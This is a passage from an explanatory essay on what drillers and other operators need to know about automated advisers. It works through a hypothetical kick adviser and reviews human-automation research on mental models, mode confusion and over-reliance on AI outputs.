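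Some participants also kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was gone. For an operator this is arguably worse than following a bad output, because it damages the domain knowledge on which the operator bases later expectations. A driller who has seen the adviser give no warning through a hundred small pit gains may start to regard them as normal, and would then see nothing odd when it gives no warning at the next one.

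The obvious defence is to form the expectation first. Before the pumps stop, the driller can say aloud how much mud should come back and for how long, then compare that with what happens. The student teams who did this with logic puzzles rejected more of the AI's correct answers. That drawback is probably smaller on a rig, because the driller can respond to a disagreement with a quick flow check instead of rejecting the AI's answer.

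### When workload removes the check

Judging an output takes time. When Rosbach and colleagues gave experts only ten seconds per image for half of the images, the weight the experts put on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful changes of mind were equally frequent with and without the time limit, at 19 in 280 assessments, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 otherwise. Even when hurried, the experts did better with the AI than without it, so relying on it was reasonable, though it occasionally led to large errors. The researchers acknowledge that an on-screen countdown is a crude substitute for the pressure of a busy shift.

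An operator who is short of time has to skip some of the steps. The invented figures for the kick adviser give an idea of how much time this can lose. Over 10,000 periods, a driller who runs a flow check at every warning and keeps drilling whenever there is no warning will make 495 unnecessary checks and miss 10 kicks. The checks take about 248 hours, while the missed kicks, at 269 hours each, take about 2,690 hours.

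Suppose the driller also kept someone watching the return line, and checked whenever that person reported fast-flowing mud, even without a warning from the adviser. If the person reported it in 80 per cent of kicks and 8 per cent of normal periods, the crew would catch 8 of the 10 missed kicks but make about 750 more unnecessary checks. The extra checks would take 376 hours and save roughly 2,150. The real gain would be smaller, because a kick too slight for the adviser to detect is probably hard for a person to see too. A busy crew is also likely to stop watching the return line before it stops answering alarms, because a quiet return line doesn't prompt a response the way an alarm does.

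## How to work out which details the operator can do without

A driller who has seconds to judge an output can't go through everything about the kick adviser, so someone has to choose which facts to teach. Trainers mostly do this by intuition. For machines whose behaviour an engineer can write out in full, there is a more systematic test. A detail can be left out if its absence never causes the operator to wrongly predict something the task depends on.

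### Checking an operator's model against the machine

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, turn this test into a procedure. They begin with four elements:

- **The machine**, drawn as a diagram of states and transitions. A state is a mode the machine can be in. A transition is a change of state, which an event triggers. The operator causes some events, and others happen automatically.
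- **The task**, which divides the states into classes. The operator has to know which class the machine is in and which it is about to enter, but not the exact state.
- **The interface**, meaning the events that the display reports.
- **The user model**, a simpler diagram of the machine, which represents what the manual and the training teach.

Their main example is a vehicle transmission with eight states: three in low gear, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes gear with a lever, and the transmission shifts automatically between the states within each gear. Pushing the lever up selects medium from two of the low states but high from the third, so a driver who thinks of low gear as a single state can't predict what the lever will do.

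To check a user model, an analyst runs the machine and user-model diagrams side by side, applying each event to both. This can reveal two kinds of mismatch. In an *error state*, the user model puts the machine in the wrong class. Heymann and Degani tried a user model that split low gear into two states, and found that after one automatic up-shift it predicted high gear when the transmission would go to medium. In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a change that appears on the display but is missing from the user model, so the operator sees a message that was not explained in training. If neither mismatch can occur, the user model is correct for the task.

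*Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) uses a related standard called full control. The operator must always know exactly which commands are available and be prepared for anything the machine might display. The operator may also expect a few messages that never come, because allowing this can make the model simpler.

### How to merge states

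If the machine behaves deterministically, a complete copy of its diagram will always pass the check, but nobody could learn that copy for a large system. Heymann and Degani therefore look for the smallest diagram that still passes. An operator doesn't need to tell two states apart if they belong to the same class and every sequence of events possible from both leads to two states that also share a class. Heymann and Degani call such states compatible.

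The procedure for finding them is mechanical:

1. List every pair of states, and rule out each pair whose members belong to different classes.
2. For each remaining pair, take every event that can happen in both states and note which two states it leads to.
3. If an event leads to a pair already ruled out, rule out the original pair as well. Repeat until a full pass rules out nothing new.
4. Merge the states into the largest groups in which every pair has survived, using no more groups than it takes to cover all the states.
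5. Remove any event that never changes the state in the merged diagram. Treat events with identical effects as one.

For the transmission, this leaves five states. Medium and high gear shrink to one state each, but all three low states remain. Two of the low states respond identically to the lever, but the procedure keeps them separate because after a single automatic up-shift, one would still lead to medium and the other would lead to high.

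A machine can have more than one smallest diagram, and Heymann and Degani leave the choice to designers. They accept that the chosen diagram may not be intuitive. This matters for training because people struggle to predict a system when the idea behind its behaviour doesn't come readily to mind. A slightly larger diagram with familiar groups may be easier to learn.

### A pressure controller with four states

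A hypothetical controller opens and closes a valve on a rig's mud return line to keep the well pressure steady. It switches between two control algorithms on its own. If it loses the pressure sensor, it continues with an estimated pressure.

| State | Who controls the pressure | Driller raises the pump rate | Sensor fails | Controller switches algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Controller, first algorithm, live sensor | Stays in A1 | Goes to B | Goes to A2 |
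| A2 | Controller, second algorithm, live sensor | Stays in A2 | Goes to B | Goes to A1 |
| B | Controller, estimated pressure | Goes to M | Not possible | Not possible |
| M | Driller, by hand | Stays in M | Stays in M | Not possible |

To keep the example small, the table leaves out the switch from manual back to automatic control. The driller has to know whether the controller is regulating the pressure, so A1, A2 and B form one class (automatic) and M forms the other (manual).

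Four states make six pairs. The procedure rules out A1–M, A2–M and B–M immediately because they combine automatic with manual. It rules out A1–B and A2–B at the next step because raising the pump rate leaves A1 and A2 in automatic but drops B to manual. Only A1–A2 is left. Raising the pump rate changes neither state, a sensor failure sends both to B, and a change of algorithm swaps them. No event leads to a pair that the procedure has ruled out, so A1 and A2 can merge into a single state, A.

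The driller therefore needs to distinguish three states, A, B and M. Which algorithm is running doesn't affect anything the driller has to predict, so the display doesn't need to show when the system switches algorithms.

Merging A with B would be a mistake, even though both are automatic and look the same while nothing changes. Suppose the sensor fails and the driller, who knows of only one automatic state, speeds up the pumps. The driller expects the controller to correct for the extra pressure, but it has dropped to manual and nobody is adjusting the valve.

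Small changes to the machine can change which details the operator needs. If the second algorithm could not work with an estimated pressure, a sensor failure in A2 would lead straight to manual, so A1 and A2 could no longer be merged. The driller would then need to know which algorithm was running, but would need only a label on the screen and one rule for each label, not the equations behind either algorithm.

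Which details the driller can do without also depends on the task. If one algorithm held the pressure less tightly, and the driller had to allow for this in a fragile formation, A1 and A2 would belong to different classes from the start. Heymann and Degani treat the task as given, so their procedure can't reveal that the task description omits a necessary distinction. People who know the well have to supply it.

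### When the display hides the change

Suppose the driller has learned all three states perfectly, but the screen reads "AUTO" in both A and B. Even with a correct mental model, the driller can't predict what raising the pump rate will do, because nothing shows which of the two states the controller is in. A message such as "pressure estimated" would fix this, but more training would not. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that such hidden differences can make a machine look unpredictable to a pilot even when its designer can predict it completely.

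*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a similar failure in a simulated flight from a NASA study of airline crews. The captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot changed to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which switched off the setting that limited the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. Earlier in the climb this would have been harmless, but now it cancelled the levelling off. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500. The only warning that the limit was off was the word "ALT" disappearing from a display.

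Rushby wrote down a mental model that a pilot might plausibly hold, in which the limit stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot turns it off. He then had a computer compare this model with a simplified autopilot in every combination of states the two could reach. The search found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds. It also found a new mismatch in a fix that other researchers had proposed after examining the design by hand. A test pilot in a simulator is more realistic than such a model, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

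The same technique can model forgetfulness. Rushby added an event that randomly flipped the pilot's belief about the limit, which produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on whenever the limit was set, and had the simulated pilot check it before every action. With this change, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise in the repaired design.

Drillers are especially at risk of forgetting state B. Rushby cites a suggestion that people unconsciously drop the rarely used parts of a mental model, and Barshi and colleagues warn that these models decay without repeated experience. A controller with a reliable sensor might enter B once a year. If the driller forgets B, the remaining model has only one automatic state, and that is the model that led to the mistake with the pumps. Keeping only the details that drillers use every day would therefore remove B, which they need.

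None of this shows what a particular operator believes. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) calls extracting an accurate mental model from an operator a continuing challenge. It cites a proposal to build one from questionnaires and keep refining it until it is the smallest model that is still safe. Rushby avoids the problem by testing models that training materials make plausible. A failure exposes a weakness in the design or the training, but a pass doesn't prove that a given operator has learned the model.

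### Why an AI system needs a tolerance for error

The pressure controller switches from mode B to manual every time the driller raises the pump rate. No such rule connects the kick adviser's silence to the state of the well. Even if the adviser's network is deterministic, two hours without a warning can look the same to the driller when the network's inputs were different, and a kick may have begun in one of them.

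The exact method does not allow for this. A single missed kick in ordinary drilling would make "no warning means no kick" an incorrect model, and every other rule short enough to remember would fail in the same way. Heymann and Degani assume determinism throughout and leave continuous behaviour to future research. The exact method still works for the ordinary software around the adviser's network, which has states such as "running", "sensor lost" and "muted".

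For the predictions themselves, we must tolerate some rate of mistakes rather than require that there be none. Work on causal models offers a precise way to think about this. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) compares two routes to an answer: run a detailed model and simplify its result, or simplify the situation and run a simple model on it. The gap between the two answers is the simple model's error. The paper uses the largest gap over all situations, which is zero when the simplification is exact. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also allows the error to be averaged, and to be combined across environments.

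A sensible compromise between a worst-case standard and an overall average is to average within each condition that the driller can recognise, and require every condition to pass. No rule can pass a worst-case standard, because the worst single case is always a missed kick. An average over all drilling can hide a condition in which the adviser is nearly useless.

It also makes sense to count only the mistakes that matter. If the driller expects the adviser to miss a kick and it catches it, the cost is an unnecessary flow check. The dangerous mistake is the opposite one:

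harmful error rate = kicks the driller wrongly expected the adviser to catch / all kicks in that condition

The costs of checking and of missing a problem determine how much error to tolerate. At the invented costs and rates used earlier, a flow check is worthwhile when the chance of a kick exceeds about 0.2 per cent. When the adviser is silent, the chance stays below that threshold as long as the adviser misses no more than about 17 per cent of kicks.

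Suppose the supplier tests the adviser on 1,000 recorded kicks. The adviser uses one network for shallow wells and another for deep ones. The figures are again invented.

| Condition | Kicks | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drilling, shallow-well network | 450 | 36 | 8% |
| Ordinary drilling, deep-well network | 450 | 54 | 12% |
| Mud transfers, either network | 100 | 70 | 70% |
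| All conditions | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

A driller who believes that the adviser catches kicks is wrong 16 per cent of the time, which is just inside the tolerance. During mud transfers, the same belief is wrong 70 per cent of the time, so the driller needs a separate rule not to rely on the adviser's silence during transfers. The two networks differ slightly, but the belief is wrong less than 17 per cent of the time with either, so the driller can treat them as one, like A1 and A2 in the pressure controller.

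When the stakes are higher, the driller may no longer be able to treat the networks as one. If a missed kick led to 470 lost hours instead of the 269 assumed so far, the tolerance would drop to about 10 per cent, and silence from the deep-well network would no longer be good enough. The driller would then need to know which network was running, though still not how it worked.

Stringham and colleagues likewise advise consulting the people affected when setting the threshold for teaching a failure pattern. In their example, a pattern in which a system is wrong one time in four may not be worth teaching in many uses, but could deserve attention in medical diagnosis. They also warn against patterns that are too broad. "Unreliable in complicated operations" might cover most of the kick adviser's mistakes, but it would also cover many of its successes, so the driller wouldn't know when to apply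 it.

Miss rates are hard to establish when kicks are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that the adviser misses no more than 17 per cent of kicks in some condition, a tester would need records of 17 kicks in that condition, and the adviser would have to catch them all. With fewer records, it is safest to tell the driller that nobody knows how well the adviser performs in that condition, and that its silence shouldn't be taken as strong evidence that there is no kick.

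### What the driller needs to know about the kick adviser

The lists below sort each fact by whether a driller without it would make harmful mistakes more often than the rig can tolerate. They use the invented figures from the earlier examples, so a real list would need the supplier's test results and the rig's own log.

| The driller needs to know | Why it stays on the list |
|---|---|
| The adviser warns of a possible kick but does not shut in the well. | A driller who expected it to act would lose the first minutes of a kick. |
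| Whether a warning means "like past kicks" or "unlike normal drilling". | The two kinds of system have different false alarms. |
| About 15 per cent of warnings in ordinary conditions are real, and every warning deserves at least a flow check. | Without the rate, a driller may come to ignore warnings because most are false. |
| Just after a pump restart, only about 3 per cent of warnings are real. | The driller should start with a flow check instead of shutting in the well at once. |
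| Silence means little during mud transfers, or in wells unlike those in the tests. | The miss rate is too high or unknown, and the screen looks the same as at any other time. |
| Which sensors feed the adviser, and what they can't register. | A driller may otherwise count a trace from the same sensor as independent support for a warning. |
| How the screen shows that the adviser has stopped or lost a sensor. | Silence from an adviser that isn't working looks like silence from a quiet well. |
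| What changed in the latest update. | Experience with the old version may no longer apply. |

The omissions need reasons too, since a change to the system could make any of them unsafe.

| The driller can do without | Why it can go | When it would have to come back |
|---|---|---|
| The network's layers, weights and mathematics | They don't help the driller predict when a warning is wrong. Test results do. | If the driller's job came to include maintaining the software |
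| Which of the two networks is running | Both miss few enough kicks. | If an update made one of them worse, or the stakes rose |
| The score at which the adviser raises a warning | The false alarm and miss rates already include its effect. | If the driller could adjust it |
| The overall accuracy figure | It hides the difference between warnings and silence, and between conditions. | Never, as long as the separate rates are available |
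| One-off mistakes with no known pattern | The driller can't recognise them in advance, and the miss rate already counts them. | If the log revealed a condition that they had in common |

The case for leaving out one-off mistakes is the weakest, because they may follow a pattern that nobody has found yet. Stringham and colleagues tested four automated methods for describing failure patterns, using patterns the researchers already knew. The best results came close to the known patterns, but the methods often left out important details. A rig's log is therefore still useful after the supplier has finished testing.

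A trainer can check whether drillers have absorbed the list without asking them to recite it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a deliberately weakened model of bicycle demand and had to identify the input ranges where it did badly. The researchers found the right answers by comparing the model with one trained on the full data, so general knowledge about cycling was not enough. For the kick adviser, the trainer could play recorded traces from ordinary drilling, pump restarts and mud transfers, stop each one at a warning or while the adviser is silent, and ask what the driller would do next. If drillers who had never been told about an item did as well as those who had, on a fair range of cases that included rare ones, the trainer could consider removing it from the list.

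## Experiments comparing general with detailed understanding

The lists of what a driller does and doesn't need to know are based on reasoning and invented figures. Experiments on other systems provide a partial check, because they compared people who knew only what a system did with people who also knew something about how it worked. The results seem to conflict at first, since the extra knowledge made people better at operating a control panel but worse at keeping mistakes out of a letter.

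Part of the explanation is that the researchers measured different things. A better understanding of the kick adviser might help a driller to do any of the following:

- **Predict it:** say in advance whether a set of readings will set off a warning.
- **Correct it:** get better results by changing its settings or inputs, or by working around a fault. For example, a driller might put off a mud transfer until the crew has finished a risky stretch of drilling.
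- **Catch its errors:** notice that a particular warning or silence is wrong.

An operator can be good at predicting an AI system's output and still fail to notice its errors. For example, a driller may correctly predict that the adviser will give no warning, and agree that none is needed, when both have missed a kick.

### Operating a device with and without a diagram

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) starts from two strong and opposite intuitions. One is that knowing how a machine works must help people use it. The other is that this knowledge hardly matters, since almost anyone can dial an overseas call and very few people know how the telephone system works.

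Forty people learned to use a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Everyone received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal use and eight for malfunctions. Half of the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a short description, which presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. In this description, power flowed through a booster into two storage units, called accumulators, and the knob selected which of them fed the weapon.

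| Measure | Rote group | Diagram group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct procedures over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Use of shortcuts after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The shortcuts were possible because the researchers had put pointless steps into some procedures. Someone who knew that all the power passed through the booster could tell from an unlit booster light that the weapon would not fire, and report the fault at once.

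The diagram took about 19 minutes to learn on average. It saved 76 seconds per procedure, or just under 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so people would have needed about 15 procedures to recover the time through faster learning alone.

The useful information was quite shallow. The description covered the main components, how they were connected and how each control affected the flow of power, but it did not explain how a booster or an accumulator worked, except that each could fail. In a later report on the same device, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras said the starship story was unimportant too.

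Kieras and Bovair proposed that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use that knowledge to infer what to do, and that the knowledge's relevance matters far more than its depth. In a second experiment, people worked out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who had studied the diagram reasoned from it and found the procedures in close to the minimum time. The others mostly used trial and error and reached similarly correct procedures with much more effort.

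The path from the sensors to the warning is the kick adviser's closest equivalent to the diagram, and the driller's list already covers it. The network's mathematics is more like the inside of an accumulator.

However, the diagram also made people more likely to conclude wrongly, without ever pressing the firing button, that the device could not work. The diagram group did this in roughly 49 of 928 test trials, and the rote group in about 15 of 994. Perhaps the diagram group relied on a deduction from the lights when they could have tried the button.

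The diagram also did not help people when the weapon itself had failed. It contained what they needed to diagnose the fault, but most did not use it. The main accumulator's light was on, which showed that the fault lay further along, so trying the other accumulator was pointless. A week after training, only 11 per cent of the diagram group and 21 per cent of the rote group handled this situation correctly. Most people in both groups seem to have merged the malfunction procedures into a single rule: if one accumulator doesn't work, try the other.

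### Sound and complete explanations

The control panel was simple enough to fit on one diagram. For systems that are not, someone has to decide what to simplify and what to leave out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, treated these as separate choices and borrowed two terms from logic to describe them:

- **Soundness** is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system.
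- **Completeness** is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system.

The explanation "The adviser warns when more mud comes out than goes in" is unsound if the network combines a dozen readings. An explanation that accurately describes how the network uses flow readings but never mentions gas is sound but incomplete.

The researchers tested both qualities with a program that recommended music. It found 15 listeners with similar tastes, picked artists they liked, and then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each and said why they thought the program had chosen each one. Each person had one of four sets of explanations on paper.

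| Explanation | How it described the choice of songs | What else it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Examples of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium on both | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 listeners, the program's certainty | Mostly low scores |
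| High soundness, low completeness | Examples of the real trees | 5 listeners | Some of the worst scores |
| Low soundness, high completeness | One test on one feature | All 15 listeners, the program's certainty, the flow chart | Second-best average, least trust in the explanations |

The score was the number of correct statements a person made about the program minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. The fullest explanations led to the best mental models, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected them to overwhelm people and the medium ones to be the best compromise. This result is evidence against keeping explanations as short as possible.

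Completeness seems to have mattered more than soundness. People seldom consulted the flow chart, but those who did were more likely to describe the process correctly than people who consulted any other sheet. The examples of real trees took up a lot of attention, left people with more questions, and were of little use without the flow chart to put them in context.

The explanations that did badly gave fine detail about one step and no overview. A driller's briefing would do the opposite, so the result does not clearly count against a general-level understanding, even though that is also incomplete because it leaves out the algorithm. The closest match in the experiment is the group whose explanations had low soundness and high completeness, meaning they gave the overview and a crude account of the rest. That group did fairly well but distrusted what it read, and one participant could not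 understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness. An instructor could probably avoid this distrust by saying that the course skips the calculation, instead of replacing it with a false one.

Each group had four or five people, so the experiment can only suggest a pattern. It measured how well people could describe the program, not whether they could predict the next song or identify a bad recommendation. The results therefore don't show that a fuller explanation helps people catch errors.

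All 17 participants at some point assumed the program had information it did not, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a sheet listing every input. This should concern anyone who trains operators. A driller could just as easily assume that the adviser has information about a mud transfer because everyone else on the rig knows about it.

### Catching planted mistakes

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well people catch an AI assistant's errors. They asked 48 people to write a job application letter with an assistant that offered up to five suggestions per request for continuing the text. The researchers had modified the assistant so that two in every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake. They recruited people who knew little about such tools so that the briefing would be more likely to shape their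 mental models.

Half of the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional model. The other half watched a nine-minute video with the same material plus an explanation of how the assistant worked, meant to give them a structural model. They were told that a language model produced the suggestions, software filtered them, and both the letter so far and the user's instructions affected the result. Participants learned more from the longer video. On a seven-question quiz, the structural group averaged 6.1 correct answers and the functional group 5.2.

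Rismani and colleagues expected the structural group to write letters with fewer errors, but Grammarly, a program that checks writing, suggested more corrections per word for that group. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider moderate. They reported a one-sided test, although the result went against their prediction. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.025, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2.5 per cent of the time if the videos had no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

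The researchers then explored where the errors had come from. The structural group accepted about 3.3 suggestions with planted mistakes per 300 words, and the functional group about 1.8 (p = 0.015, effect size *r* = 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Flawed suggestions made up 22.6 per cent of those the structural group accepted and 14.6 per cent of those the functional group accepted (p = 0.084, *r* = 0.25). Choosing at random would have given about 40 per cent, so both groups were avoiding mistakes, but the structural group did so less successfully.

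This result is tentative for several reasons. The researchers had not planned the second set of comparisons and did not adjust them for the number of tests they ran. Native English speakers made up 67 per cent of the functional group and 42 per cent of the structural group. The difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for native language (p = 0.073).

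The pilot study found the opposite difference, with flawed suggestions making up 22 per cent of those accepted in the functional group and 11 per cent in the structural group. It had only eight participants, too few to support a conclusion, but the reversal shows how much such figures can vary by chance. If the pilot groups were equal in size, pooling them with the main experiment would give about 16 per cent for the functional group and 21 per cent for the structural group, narrowing the gap from 8 percentage points to 5.

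Still, the experiment does not support the idea that knowing how the assistant worked helped people catch its mistakes. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much. The structural group did rate the assistant as easier to use, although the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also suggest that this group may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to how they were spelled.

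Another, simpler reason the longer video might not have helped is that spotting a misspelling requires knowing how to spell. People can know that a language model wrote the sentence and that software then filtered it without knowing which of five suggestions has a mistake. Similarly, a driller can know how the adviser's network processes flow readings without knowing whether a particular well is ballooning.

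### Seeing the weights behind a price

The four apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* had much larger samples, with 3,800 people in all. They tested how well people could predict the formula's output, and also whether seeing its weights helped them notice a bad prediction.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which worked well enough for ordinary apartments. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, making it far too high. People who caught the mistake should have estimated a much lower price themselves.

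The table shows how seeing the weights affected people's estimates for this apartment. The effect sizes are approximate conversions from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Estimates stayed closer to the bad prediction, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Closer by about 0.3 |
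| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the formula | No significant difference |
| 4, without a message | About 400 | People did not have to guess the formula's output | Closer by about 0.4 |
| 4, with a message | About 400 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No significant difference |

People who could see exactly why the prediction was too high were less likely to correct it. The effect was modest, but it appeared in three of the four experiments, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no significant difference in how closely people followed the prediction in the first three experiments.

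The paper offers two explanations. The first is that people may have anchored on their guesses about the formula. In the first two experiments, they had to guess its output before giving their own estimate, and those who understood the formula guessed a high price. If they anchored on that price, being good at predicting the system made them worse at catching its error. The second explanation is that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supports the second explanation, because it removed the guessing step and the effect remained until a message drew attention to the rooms.

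Seeing the simple formula's weights didn't make people follow its predictions for ordinary apartments more closely, even though they would have done better on average by accepting those predictions. Seeing the weights therefore didn't help people decide when to rely on the formula, whether it was right or badly wrong.

But the weights were very useful to the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing that the formula put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. They had time, were looking for a weakness, and compared the weight with what they knew about homes. The participants had a few moments with each apartment and were trying to estimate a price. A developer or trainer can look for weaknesses in an AI system as the researchers did, and warn operators about the type of case affected.

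None of the four experiments tested experts. The participants were members of the public judging apartments with a simple formula. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms whether or not the weights were shown, and an experienced driller might notice an odd well.

### Working around known failures

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) found in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that better understanding did improve results. People with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II played a short version of the game and could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had trained the helper to fail in specific situations, where it stopped attacking and only moved towards the enemy. For example, it failed when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

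Players first worked without the helper, then with it, and then with it again after studying explanations of its behaviour. The explanations replayed a game and showed which features of the situation had led to each action. An experimenter guided the players, asking them to read the explanations aloud and reflect on what they meant.

After receiving the explanations, players had better mental models and scored higher. They used the helper more when it would do well and less when it would do badly. They also found ways to help it avoid trouble, such as positioning their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone was responsible. They do not report how many people took part, so the result's precision is hard to judge.

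The players learned when the helper failed. They could use a rule about enemies in one corner and odd numbers of marines without knowing anything about the helper's layers or weights. In the terms used for the kick adviser, this is an error boundary, which belongs to a general-level understanding. The experiment is therefore good evidence for teaching failure conditions, though people sometimes cite results like this as a reason to teach how AI works in general.

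Getting players to accept these rules was difficult. Some dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures, although it performed poorly in only about a third of the rounds. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as a person who was scared or overwhelmed. Showing players clear examples of good and bad behaviour side by side helped correct these beliefs.

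The same paper shows why developers may have to find failure conditions by testing. The researchers had earlier trained a network to play the arcade game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. The network had learned good moves for familiar situations but no general rule, so no explanation could have given a sensible reason for its moves. Unlike the apartment formula's weakness, which anyone could find by reading the formula, the network's weakness became visible only when the researchers changed the game.

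Other work suggests that knowing how a system reaches its outputs can help people correct it. Kulesza and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which people who came to understand a music recommender better were also better at adjusting it to their tastes. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed automatically. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who knew only how to use the controls. Understanding the logic probably helped because drivers could work out when the system would fail, much as people with the diagram could work out what to do with a broken accumulator.

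### Automation in aircraft and nuclear plants

Tasks involving games and letters are very different from work in a control room. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, reviews what the nuclear industry could learn from research on making automation visible to its operators. It includes no new experiment.

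"Transparency" has two opposite meanings. It can mean that operators see into the automation, including its goals, activities and inner workings, or that they see through it, as if it weren't there. Electronic stability control in cars is transparent in the second sense. It corrects a skid without telling the driver how, and it saves thousands of lives a year.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when designers hide a system that operators need to understand. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The company assumed that pilots would never need to deal with MCAS, and left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots had to counteract a system that their training had not explained.

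The MCAS case is a strong argument against telling operators nothing, but it doesn't show that they need to understand the algorithm. The pilots hadn't been told that MCAS existed, which sensor it relied on, what it did to the aircraft or how it could fail. A general understanding includes all of these facts. Drivers can use stability control without knowing such things because they don't have to judge its output or take over from it. A kick adviser is different because the driller has to respond to every warning.

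Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on the best-known framework for deciding what automation should show its users, which US military researchers had developed. Showing operators more information only sometimes improved their performance. Effects on workload were mostly weak or statistically insignificant, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also interpreted the framework in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. The reviewers conclude that there is not yet a sufficient technical basis for using the framework to design control rooms, and they warn that showing everything would almost certainly overload operators.

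The review suggests three possible levels of operator understanding in future plants. With *full comprehension*, operators deeply understand the automation's inner workings. With *minimal comprehension*, the automation is invisible to them. Between these is *attainable comprehension*, in which operators get a simplified rationale that lets them justify and trust the decisions of a system they can't fully understand.

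The middle option sounds similar to a general-level understanding but has a different emphasis. A simplified rationale can make operators trust a system without showing them when not to. A driller who learns that the adviser compares the current well with thousands of earlier ones has a reason to believe its warnings but cannot tell which are false. Skraaning and colleagues found no established method for designing systems of the middle kind and recommend testing any proposed design with operators in realistic conditions.

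### How much detail each task needs

Sorting the experiments by what they measured removes most of the apparent contradiction between them. In the table, "understanding" includes describing a system as well as predicting its behavior, because some studies didn't test predictions.

| Study | What the better-informed people learned | Understanding or predicting | Correcting or working around | Catching errors |
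|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kieras and Bovair | How components and controls connect | Better | Better, with more shortcuts | Mixed: good use of some lights, but more false conclusions that the device was broken |
| Kulesza and colleagues | A full and accurate account of the program | Better | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rismani and colleagues | How the assistant produced suggestions | Better | No significant difference in edits or instructions | Worse, with much uncertainty |
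| *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* | The weights of a formula | Better with two features, worse with eight | Not tested | Worse in three experiments, no different in one |
| Druce and colleagues | When the helper failed | Better | Better | Better at choosing when to use it |

Predicting a system's output and catching its errors require different knowledge. Knowing how the system works helps a person predict the output, but this is often unnecessary because the output is already on the screen. To catch an error, the person needs some idea of the correct answer, which comes from domain knowledge, or needs to know that the output is unreliable in this kind of case. An explanation of the algorithm provides neither unless somebody works out its consequences.

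People may not need to know the algorithm to predict what a system will do. Participants in the ranking experiment predicted a deep learning model's choices without any description of it. Knowing a system's limits also doesn't guarantee that people will use its output better, and the radiologists' tutorials left open whether it helps.

These results support teaching drillers how sensor readings lead to a warning, how the whole system works in outline, and when it fails. They give no reason to expect that learning the mathematics would help drillers catch a kick that the adviser missed. They also suggest that a timely prompt, such as "mud transfer in progress: adviser unreliable", may help more than an explanation given months earlier.

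The case against teaching more detail is weaker than the case for teaching these basics. Detail seemed to do harm in two sets of experiments, but the participants were letter-writers and members of the public, and they were not first taught when the system fails. An extra hour on neural networks might not harm a driller who already knew this, though that hour could have been spent on practice.

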